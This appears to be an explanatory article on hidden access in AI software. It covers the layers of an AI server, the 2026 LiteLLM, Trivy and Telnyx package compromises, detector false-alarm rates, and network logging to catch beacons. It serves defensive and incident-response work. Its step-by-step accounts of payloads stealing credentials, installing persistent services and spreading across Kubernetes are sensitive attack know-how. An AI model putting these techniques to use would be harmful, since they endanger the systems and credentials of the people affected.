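# Remote access tools and back doors in AI software: finding hidden access and judging whether a system can be trusted

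## Remote access tools, back doors and the layers of an AI system

A back door is a hidden way to access a computer system, or change its behaviour, that bypasses the system's normal checks. A remote access tool is a program that lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, whether the owner installed it or an intruder planted it. Both are old concerns in computer security, but they matter particularly for artificial intelligence because developers rarely write an AI system from scratch. They assemble it from thousands of outside packages, programs and model files, any of which can give a stranger hidden access. In NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, security agencies from eight countries sort the parts of an AI system into data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and warn that attackers can exploit weaknesses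 in each.

### Remote control, outside contact and dormant code

Suspected hidden access may be a tool that lets someone operate the machine, software that contacts outside addresses without permission, or a dormant back door, and each leaves different traces.

Most remote access tools are ordinary products that support staff use to fix faults and install programs on computers they cannot reach in person. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that the remote person can control the computer as if they were a local user, with the local user's permissions or the software's own. Many of the tools also have persistence, which in malicious software means any change that makes it start again after a restart or after someone removes its package.

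The same program becomes a threat when nobody authorised it. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress found intruders using legitimate remote management software in 45% of the incidents it recorded on individual computers in the first quarter of 2026. In one incident, a fake service agreement installed one tool and the intruder then added three more, so deleting any one would have left three ways in. Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri (2026) of Microsoft describe the same tactic in *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access*, with one tool installing a second. Such software appeals to intruders partly because it does not always set off security tools, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in its *JCDC RMM Cyber Defense Plan* (2023). An approved copy and a rogue copy can run the same installer and connect to the same vendor's servers,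 so inspecting the program will often not show whether it was authorised, though a list of who approved what might.

A commercial remote access service also turned up as a back door in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The service, CloudSail, started whenever the robot did, and the documentation never mentioned it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, reported that anyone with the right key could take complete control of the robot and use it to reach the owner's network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) described clear evidence of this sort as rare in widely sold consumer technology. Unitree disputed the label in a statement to a news site, TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, calling the matter a vulnerability and blaming hackers who had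 illegally obtained the key. That may be true, but the service would still fit the usual definition of a back door, which does not depend on the maker's motives. The entry in the US standards institute's glossary, NIST's *backdoor*, defines it as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system.

Software can also contact outside addresses while nobody is operating the machine. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1, a humanoid also made by Unitree, connected to servers in China within seconds of starting and sent a status report every 300 seconds without the user's knowledge. Planted software often does much the same by sending a beacon, a short, repeated connection to its command server, the attacker's machine that sends it orders and receives its data. In either case, someone watching the network sees a small message leave at regular intervals and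 has to find out who receives it and whether anyone agreed to it. A program that makes such connections may also give outsiders some control of the machine. One of the G1's communicating programs, for example, received updates and commands.

A latent back door does nothing observable until a trigger, which is a particular input, date or circumstance, activates it. Until then there may be no remote session to find and no traffic to record, because the payload, the part of malicious software that does the harm, has never run. The trigger condition is built into code or weights, so an inventory of installed programs would show only the name of something the owner meant to install. A remote access tool that an attacker has installed but not yet used is not latent in this sense, because an inventory could reveal it. Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* describes a copy of the remote tool ScreenConnect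 that arrived when a user clicked a lure in February and that the attacker first used in July. An inventory could have revealed it during those five months.

### The layers of an AI server

An AI server is a stack of layers, each of which relies on those beneath it. Arbaugh and Farber (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, observed that higher layers take the integrity of lower ones as an axiom. A program that asks the operating system for a list of files, for example, usually has no other way to learn whether the list is complete. A back door can therefore deceive the layers above its own. From the bottom up, a typical server looks like this:

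1. Firmware is the software built into the motherboard and chips, and it runs before anything else. A back door there could control the whole computer and deceive every layer above.
2. The operating system, usually Linux, shares out memory, files and network connections among programs. A back door there could read or alter all of these, and could deceive everything from the drivers up, security scanners included, by omitting itself from the lists they request.
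3. Drivers are the programs through which the operating system works the hardware, above all the GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. A back door there could copy or change the numbers that pass through, and Python and the inference engine would accept the altered results as genuine.
4. Python is the language of most machine learning software, and its packages are ready-made pieces of code. A back door in a package could do whatever the account that runs it may do, such as read training data, and could deceive the inference engine as well as any test written in Python.
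5. The inference engine is the program that loads a trained model and computes its outputs. A back door there could record every request and replace the answers, so that users and connected tools attribute to the model something it never produced.
6. The model file is the file in which people store and share a trained model, and in some formats it can also contain executable code. A back door there could control whatever the loading program controls, and could substitute different weights for the ones the publisher trained.
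7. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A back door there controls only the outputs, but it could deceive the tools and people that act on them.
8. Connected tools are the search engines, databases, mail accounts or command lines that a model can use. A back door there could control whatever the tool can reach, and has only the system's users left above it to deceive, though it could also feed the model false information.

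The host is the computer that trains or runs a model, along with its operating system and installed software. It includes the first five layers.

At the bottom layer, servers in data centres carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine, watch its screen and update its firmware from afar. It is in effect a remote access tool built into the motherboard. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers took apart controller firmware that is common across the industry. They found 18 vulnerabilities, wrote nine working attacks, and used the controller to open a command line on the server's own operating system without any user's password. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026),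 security programs on the server may detect little of this because they run above the controller, and an intruder in the controller could keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled. Neither source reports an actual intrusion.

The compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, can corrupt almost anything on the list, though it is not listed itself. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes altering a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the Unix login program. A second alteration makes the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiles a clean copy of its own source code. Thompson could then remove both changes from the compiler's source code, and the login program would still accept the secret password. Reading a program's source code therefore cannot show that it has no back door if nobody has checked the compiler. Thompson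 expected such alterations to be harder to detect in lower layers of a system.

Arbaugh and Farber proposed checking each layer before it starts, beginning at the bottom. This still assumes that the hardware is sound. Tampered GPUs could corrupt models, insert back doors or leak information, according to the 2025 review *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

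Control of an upper layer can also extend to the layers below it. A back door in the weights can by itself control only the model's output, but if the model operates a command line, that output may delete files or open connections on the host. In May 2026, US and Australian agencies issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human intervention. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies warned that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models and give attackers more points of entry. They advised organisations to start with lower-risk tasks.

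### How outside code reaches the machine

The software supply chain is all the people, code, files and services that go into a finished system. Much of the code comes from package registries, public sites where programmers download packages. Python's main registry, PyPI, holds nearly 640,000 of them, and anyone can upload one, as *CHASE* (2026) notes. One command installs a package along with the other packages it needs, so developers routinely install code by people they have never heard of. Attackers exploit this by uploading malicious packages with names that resemble popular ones, or by releasing a harmful update to a package that used to be harmless. In March 2024, attackers uploaded so many malicious look-alikes at once that PyPI briefly stopped accepting new packages. Users of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, received compromised releases from PyPI itself.

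An automated build pipeline usually sits between the programmer and the registry. Whenever the code changes, the pipeline downloads the required packages, tests the result, compiles or bundles it, and often publishes it. Nobody reads the incoming code at each run. To publish, the pipeline needs an access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a name and password. Anyone who copies the token can do whatever it permits. A harmful package that runs inside one project's pipeline may therefore steal that project's token, and the package's author can then use it to publish a harmful version of the project.

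The owner of a service can disable a token by revoking it. Unitree did this for the Go1 two days after the researchers went public. But the remote access service remained on the robots, and AHA! advised owners to disable it because the manufacturer could issue a new token at any time.

### Stolen data and altered results

The same attack can let someone read data without permission, which breaks confidentiality, or change it, which breaks integrity. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack from earlier research on Arm's Mali graphics chips. An attacker who already controls the core of the operating system loads malicious firmware onto a small controller inside the chip. The firmware can then copy protected data out of the chip's memory at more than 40 megabytes a second. It can also change an AI classifier's answers while everything looks normal from outside.

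A network monitor may catch stolen data as it leaves the machine, but it can miss an altered answer, which need not cause any unusual traffic. Testing the answers can miss data theft, because a system can send every user's request to a stranger and still answer each one correctly.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can flag something harmless (a false positive) or pass something harmful (a false negative). *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a false positive in which three leading scanners all marked a harmless PyPI package as malicious, mainly because of a rule about suspicious links. As an example of a false negative, *CHASE* cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

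The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. When threats are rare, even a modest rate produces more false alarms than real ones. A university lecture, UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, uses a small example. Suppose that 1% of network connections are attacks, and that the detector judges attacks and harmless connections correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 connections:

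- 10 are attacks, of which the detector flags 9 and misses 1;
- 990 are harmless, of which it flags 99.

That makes 108 alarms, of which 99, or about 92%, are false. With one attack in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be false. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the threat is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

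Package registries are close to the one-in-a-thousand case. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, roughly 2,500 a day, and found 2.48 malicious ones a day. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector also raised 2.18 false alarms a day, so a little over half the alarms were real. A rate of 10% would have produced about 250 false alarms a day. PyPI itself began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because there were too many false positives to handle.

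A very low false-alarm rate does help. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 144 of 64,348 PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were users' test demos. But the reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the number of malicious packages the detector missed is unknown. Attackers also work to evade detectors. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised the code of malicious packages without changing what it did, the packages got past several leading detectors 87% of the time.

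A single confirmed find, such as an unauthorised remote tool, a beacon to a command server or a trigger in a package, is enough to show that a system has hidden access. If a search finds nothing, the defender still needs evidence that there is none. A clean scan is weak evidence when the scanner misses a lot, or when it runs above a layer that gives it false information. High simulation accuracy, the share of correct results a system gives on test cases, replayed data or a simulated environment, is also weak evidence, because a latent back door can leave every result correct until its trigger appears. Stronger evidence would have to cover how the system was made. It might include provenance, a verifiable record of who built a piece of software, from what source and by what process, and attestation, a signed statement by hardware or a build service of what software it loaded or built.

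## How compromised packages gave attackers access to AI machines

LiteLLM is a package for calling language models. Some developers build it into their own software, and others run it as a proxy, a shared server that holds an organisation's keys to its model accounts and forwards requests. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the Python package registry. The maintainers, PyPI and the engineer who raised the alarm have published accounts that differ on how long the releases were available. A defender who relies on the wrong figure could miss an affected machine.

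### The theft of the publishing token

The attack began in another project, Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Many developers run it automatically in their build pipelines. According to Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, attackers stole a privileged access token from the project's automation in late February. They kept some access after 1 March because the team had not replaced all of its credentials. On 19 March they published a malicious version of the scanner. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so projects that used one of those labels to get an old version received the attackers' code.

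According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), this code read the memory of a pipeline's build process, searched the usual places for credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that differed from Aqua Security's name by two swapped letters. If the transfer failed, the code could use the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the data there. An unfamiliar repository in an organisation's account could therefore be a sign of the theft.

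LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. It installed whatever version of Trivy it was offered instead of a fixed one. It stored permanent credentials for publishing releases in environment variables, which a running program can read. And all its steps shared those variables, so Trivy could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

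Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) dates the theft of the token to 24 March, the day of the malicious releases, but it may have happened earlier. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a copy of the advisory on Trivy, the malicious scanner was available for about three hours on 19 March, and the GitHub component for about twelve hours, until early on 20 March. Two more malicious versions were on Docker's public registry for about ten hours on 22 and 23 March. Unless LiteLLM's pipeline ran a stored copy, the attackers had probably held the token for more than a day before they used it, and perhaps for nearly five days. In the meantime, the pipeline could have returned to a clean scanner and shown nothing wrong. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that such tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one much later even if nobody noticed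 the original break-in.

### What the two releases did

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, with the payload in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. The payload ran only when a program loaded the proxy, so a developer who used only other parts of the package would not have triggered it.

Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts and runs certain lines in them as code. The payload therefore ran whenever Python started in an environment containing the package, even if no program there used LiteLLM. PyPI reports that the malware ran on installation, so a build pipeline that installed LiteLLM could have had its credentials stolen even if it never started the finished application.

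Datadog breaks the payload down into steps:

1. It collected passwords, access tokens, SSH keys (which let their holder log in to other machines), cloud credentials and the history of typed commands.
2. It encrypted the collection on the victim's machine.
3. It sent the result to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. The attackers had registered the address only the day before, according to Snyk.
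4. It installed persistence, by writing a program called `sysmon.py` to a hidden settings folder and registering it as a service, a program that the operating system starts by itself.
5. The service contacted a second address at intervals, then downloaded and ran whatever program the attackers chose to put there.
6. If it found a suitable token for Kubernetes, which runs software across a group of machines, it tried to install the same service on every machine in the group.

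Because of the last step, a search limited to machines with LiteLLM installed could miss infected ones. A single pipeline or server with the right token could have spread the service to computers that had never downloaded the package.

The encryption makes it hard to measure the loss. Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* points out that only the attackers hold the key to the stolen data. A defender who recorded the network traffic can show that data left, and roughly how much, but not which passwords it contained. Trend Micro, a security company, counted more than 50 categories of secrets that the payload searched for, so it is safest to assume that it took everything it could reach.

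The service's description was "System Telemetry Service", which an administrator could mistake for part of the operating system. Snyk reports that the service contacted its command server every five minutes, while Safety reports an initial five-minute pause and then a check about every 50 minutes. Searching the network logs for only one of these intervals might therefore find nothing. When Snyk looked, the server was returning links to YouTube, which Safety found the service ignored. An infected machine in that state would have sent only its small beacon, but the attackers could have changed the link at any time and run a program of their choice.

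Analysts also differ on which address received the stolen data. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says the two releases sent it to different servers. Datadog and Snyk describe the same payload in both releases, which sent stolen data to one address and used the other for commands. Any contact with either address in old logs is a reason to investigate, because both belonged to the attackers.

### Discovery through a crashing laptop

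Callum McMahon, the engineer at the AI company FutureSearch who raised the alarm, installed LiteLLM unintentionally. A plug-in for the code editor Cursor depended on it and downloaded the newest version at 10:58, six minutes after it was uploaded. McMahon's own project was fixed to an older, safe version, but this didn't protect him because the plug-in downloaded LiteLLM separately.

About 11,000 Python processes then brought the laptop almost to a halt. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces this to a mistake by the attackers. Their startup file launched a second copy of Python to steal data. The second copy read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09.

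FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation that McMahon then carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent first concluded, wrongly, that the strange encoded commands were a normal product of developer tools, possibly its own, and reported no sign of malware or persistence. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the startup file inside the LiteLLM package. It then found that the malware had created `sysmon.py` two minutes before the shutdown, but the file was empty. The forced restart had interrupted the back door's installation, though quite possibly not the theft.

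At 11:58, a fresh download in an isolated container (a closed-off environment for running software) confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the malicious release. McMahon reported it to PyPI and then to LiteLLM, and posted a public warning minutes later. The agent had deleted the two copies of the startup file that it found, but the laptop was still infected, and the plug-in triggered the malicious package again when McMahon reopened Cursor.

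Other people saw the same symptoms. Trend Micro describes production servers failing that day with processors at full load and memory exhausted, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. The attackers tried to obscure the public discussion of the problem on the project's own page. Snyk counted 88 junk comments posted there from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds, and the attackers then closed the discussion with a LiteLLM maintainer's account.

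### Forty minutes or three hours

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM releases were on PyPI. The project's incident report, *Security Update* (2026), gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 with a quarantine, which stops people from downloading a package. Snyk gives about three hours, ending at roughly 13:38. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

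PyPI's figure is the most convincing because the registry carried out the quarantine and its timings match a separate record. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that was 11:58, the minute McMahon emailed PyPI. On the same count, the quarantine came at about 13:11. The two short estimates cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded a working copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI more than half an hour after it would have been removed by either estimate. Snyk's estimate is about 27 minutes too long by PyPI's count, but overestimating the time is much less dangerous for a defender than underestimating it.

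LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time the team and PyPI had deleted the releases. This window is more cautious than LiteLLM's headline figure and better for a search, but it may still be too narrow for an organisation that keeps its own copies of packages, since those copies would have remained after the deletion.

The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) splits the larger total into about 102,000 downloads of 1.82.8 and about 17,000 of 1.82.7, so most were of the version whose malicious code ran whenever Python started.

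Neither count measures how many machines were infected. A pipeline may download the same package dozens of times a day, but a single download may also go into a container image, a packaged copy of a whole software environment, that later runs on hundreds of servers.

Exposure depended heavily on whether a project had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were taking the latest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, of which 88% would have accepted a malicious version. Many of their users may not have known that LiteLLM was on their machines. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its makers had pinned the versions of the packages inside it.

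### What the attackers kept

PyPI could remove the packages but could not recover the stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Companies linked to the archive should find out which of their credentials were in it, though their presence there does not prove that an intruder entered their systems.

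Some of those credentials still worked almost five months after the theft, according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Beaumont, adds that affected organisations had publicly said they had replaced all their compromised keys. An intruder with a working key does not need malware, so a scan of the original machine could find nothing while the intruder was using the company's cloud account.

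Stolen credentials also spread the attack to other projects. Between the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises, the attackers released a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole publishing tokens for npm, the main JavaScript registry, found which packages each token could publish, and released infected versions of them. Three days after the LiteLLM compromise, malicious releases of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. An organisation that publishes software therefore has to check whether attackers published any of its recent releases.

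### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, lists the new protections, including a private repository for releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's root-cause analysis. In May, someone accidentally put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked that one. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the service and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

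The laptop rule might still have stopped the release, but the team had relaxed it that week to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The build took its code from a repository whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by one hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malware, so users could not have detected it by checking the signature.

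This payload also ran whenever Python started and stole credentials. A separate part checked a file on GitHub for a server address, so that it could download and run more code from that server. Developers' machines contact GitHub all day, so this traffic would be harder to notice than a connection to an unknown domain. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, reports that the downloads were meant to happen hourly, but that researchers saw only test values in the file before GitHub removed it. Ankura also notes that nobody has established a link to the March attackers.

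This time, several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), an Italian news report. It still stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. The container images, which had been safe in March, also contained the malware and remained available for about two and a half hours. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models the keys could run at the victims' expense.

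Checking for the October malware could also run it. People usually use pip, Python's package installer, to see which version of a package is installed. But pip is itself a Python program, so running it on an infected machine started the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the files from the command line without starting Python, and warned that finding none of them did not mean the machine was safe.

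### Comparing the cases

Attackers compromised several other AI tools in 2026. LiteLLM reports that on 11 May researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was Mistral AI's package for calling its models. LiteLLM's users were safe from the malicious Mistral package because LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and never installs the package.

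PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, reportedly had a compromised release, 2.6.3, in April. In the same month, a malicious release of Xinference, a program for running models, reportedly stole credentials but did not install a way to keep access to the machine. In October, a Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace reportedly added an SSH key. If an attacker's key is on a machine's list of accepted keys, the attacker can log in through the machine's ordinary remote login, and deleting the extension does not remove the key.

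The three compromises with the fullest public timings are those of LiteLLM in March and October and of Telnyx:

| Release | Entry point | What it took or left behind | How it came to light | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Publishing token stolen through the Trivy scanner | Took credentials; left a service that fetched further programs | Crashing machines | 2 hours 32 minutes |
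| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, March 2026 | Access token exposed through Trivy, according to PyPI | Took credentials, using code hidden in an audio file | Reports from trusted users, which set off an automatic quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Leaked key that nobody revoked, then stolen GitHub tokens | Took credentials; left startup files and a program that looked for more code to run | Security companies, within six minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

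In all three cases, attackers put malicious code into a real package that people already used, so checking for look-alike names would not have protected developers. The attacks in the first two rows both trace back to a single theft involving a scanner that the packages' users may never have heard of.

### After the package is gone

An administrator who uninstalled the malicious release in March and moved to a clean version would have left `sysmon.py` running, because the service did not need LiteLLM once it was in place. The service would also have remained on any other machine it had reached through Kubernetes. A package inventory taken the next day would have looked normal on all of them. It is more useful to find out which machines ever installed the release, and build logs and download caches are more likely to show that than a list of what is installed now.

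Attackers may still have access even when an investigation finds no persistence on the machine, because the payload may already have stolen credentials. McMahon's laptop had an empty `sysmon.py` and no working back door, but the payload had run for several minutes and the laptop was full of SSH keys and cloud credentials. The Xinference attack, as reported, didn't need persistence. In such cases, the evidence of continuing access may be in the logs of the services that the stolen keys open, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a new account that nobody requested.

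Those logs may be incomplete too. In October the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release process, which left LiteLLM's investigators with less evidence. For the March attack, Datadog advised separating machines that merely had the package from those that probably ran it, but not treating any machine as safe without proof that the payload never ran. That standard is demanding but reasonable here, because replacing a key usually does far less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

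### Compromises that nobody has found

These cases include only malicious releases that someone caught, so they do not show that such releases usually last just two to four hours. If the March attackers had tested their startup file properly, the laptop would not have crashed, McMahon would have had no reason to look, and the theft would have finished in the background. Scanners or other users might still have noticed the release, but the record does not show whether that would have happened later that day or much later.

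The known cases may also have been unusually easy to detect. They involved popular packages, and the payloads took everything they could from every machine, so thousands of people and several security companies had a chance to notice. Far fewer people would have that chance if a malicious release activated only on one company's computers, or if the compromised package had only a few hundred users.

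## Finding unauthorised network contact

Planted software has to use the network to send out stolen data or receive commands, however well it is hidden on the machine. To find that contact, a defender records every outbound connection, identifies the program that made each one, and investigates any connection to a destination that isn't permitted.

### Recording connections and tracing them to programs

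Investigators should record the suspect machine's traffic somewhere the machine does not control, such as the router or firewall it passes through or a cloud provider's network log, because a compromised operating system can hide a back door's connections. A server's baseboard management controller often has its own network port, so the operating system may have no record of the controller's traffic. The recording also has to cover every network connection the machine has, because a server with a second network card or a robot with a mobile data connection might bypass the router.

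Router logs record addresses and times but not program names, so the defender also needs a log from the machine itself showing which process (running program) opened each connection. Matching the two logs by time, destination and port number links each connection to a process. The machine has to keep this log continuously, because many connections last less than a second and a list of those open at one moment would miss most beacons. On an AI machine the process is often called "python", so the log should also include the full command, the account that ran it and the container it ran in.

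Comparing the router's records with the machine's log can expose a back door. If the router recorded a connection that is missing from the machine's log, the cause may be harmless, such as clocks that disagree or another device that shares the same address. Once the defender has ruled out harmless causes, the most likely explanations are that something hid the connection or that it came from below the operating system.

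### What each kind of record reveals

A name lookup is the request a machine sends to turn a domain name into a numerical address. A flow record summarises one connection, much as a line on an itemised phone bill summarises a call. Most traffic now uses an encryption protocol called TLS, but outsiders can still read part of the exchange that opens each connection.

| Record | What it reveals | What it can miss |
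|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Which domain names the machine asked for, when, and which addresses it received | Contact with a numerical address built into the malware; lookups that the machine encrypts |
| Flow records | Both addresses and ports, the start time, the duration and the amount of data sent each way | The domain name and the content |
| Encrypted-connection metadata | Usually the server name that the program requested and the encryption settings it offered | The content; newer protocols also hide the server's certificate and sometimes its name |

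No single type of network record is enough. Alageel and Maffeis (2025), in *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, point out that the common NetFlow format has no field for domain names or encryption settings, and that some malware avoids DNS lookups by connecting directly to a fixed IP address. A defender with both flow records and DNS logs could notice a connection without a preceding lookup, but harmless programs also make such connections when they reuse an address they looked up earlier.

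The encryption settings also form a rough fingerprint of the program that made the connection. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, computed the fingerprint of a Python program and found no match in a public database of fingerprints from malicious programs. The fingerprint did show that the traffic came from a program other than a browser, but that is little help on an AI machine, where most traffic comes from Python programs.

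### Lists of permitted destinations

An outbound allowlist lists the destinations that a machine may contact. Each entry should name the program or job, the exact destination, the reason for the contact and the person who approved it. The defender can start by logging contacts that are not on the list, then block them once the list is complete. Building the list by copying last month's traffic is risky, because if the machine was already infected, the attacker's command server would go on the list.

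Unauthorised contact is harder to find on AI machines because much of their legitimate traffic is large. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a training job may upload a file of that size every few hours to save its progress. A few megabytes of stolen passwords would not show up in a graph of total traffic. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) suggests that remote access tools may be detectable because they cause large, frequent or persistent transfers. On a training server, a rule that flagged such transfers would mostly flag ordinary work. Measuring uploads separately for each program and destination is more useful. For example, an upload of several gigabytes to a new address would be suspicious on a server that only answers questions with a few paragraphs of text.

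Model downloads are another difficulty, because hosting sites often serve the files from a storage network shared with many other customers. One solution is to have a single machine download models and packages, check them, and pass them to the others. The training and inference machines then need to contact very few outside destinations, perhaps none.

Many packages also send telemetry, such as usage statistics, or check for new versions by default. Turning this off everywhere makes any remaining contact of this kind easier to notice, which is useful because attackers disguise their traffic as telemetry, as they did with the service that the March LiteLLM payload installed. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a malicious release of mrmustard, a Python library for quantum computing, that sent stolen credentials to an address beginning with "metrics". The release also collected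 lists of GPUs and queued jobs, so its makers apparently expected it to run on research clusters.

For each contact that is not on the list, the defender needs to find out who owns the destination, when they registered it, which program made the contact and when the contact began. It helps to compare the machine with another that does the same job. If only one of two supposedly identical servers contacts an address, or if the contact began minutes after a package update, the defender can start by investigating the difference between the servers or the update. If nobody can explain the contact, it is safest to block it at the router and keep the logs.

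### An unexpected destination in a build job

Allowlists work well for build jobs because a job that tests and packages code tends to contact the same few places every time. In March 2025 this regularity exposed the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a component for GitHub's build service that lists which files a code change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. Sharma (2025) reports in *Harden-Runner detection* that a monitoring tool from StepSecurity raised the alarm when an unexpected destination appeared in a job's traffic. StepSecurity co-founder kurmiashish explained in a forum comment that the tool had already generated a baseline of expected outbound calls.

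No one on the project had noticed the change. According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker disguised it as a routine update from an automated program, and the project merged it automatically. The attacker then pointed the existing version labels at the malicious code, as other attackers did with Trivy a year later. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 affected labels.

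That code downloaded a script that searched the build process's memory for passwords and tokens and printed them in the job's log. The unexpected destination was the site that supplied the script. The security advisory, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, identifies it as the address GitHub uses to serve code snippets that users share. A list that permitted all of GitHub would have let the download through. StepSecurity's tool caught it because the job had no history of using that address.

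The tool did not detect the secrets leaving. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes StepSecurity, which found no evidence that the code sent them to any remote destination. The attacker may not have needed the code to send them, because anyone can read secrets in the build logs of a public repository. Every build job sends its log to GitHub, so this traffic would not have looked unusual to a network monitor.

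StepSecurity puts the start of the attack at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March, while Esler puts the malicious change at 16:57, so a search of old build logs should start from the earlier time. The search should also cover reviewdog/action-setup, a second component that attackers compromised at around the same time. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) describes that compromise as a possible route into tj-actions.

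### Why a familiar address proves little

Malware can put a false name on its traffic. Operators of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a company's defences that intruders also use, can make its messages resemble visits to a well-known website. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 120,000 copies of the tool found online between 2018 and 2022. They most often imitated the download site of jQuery (a popular JavaScript library) and Amazon's site, followed by Windows Update. A defender can catch some of this by checking whether the destination IP address belongs to the company named in the traffic.

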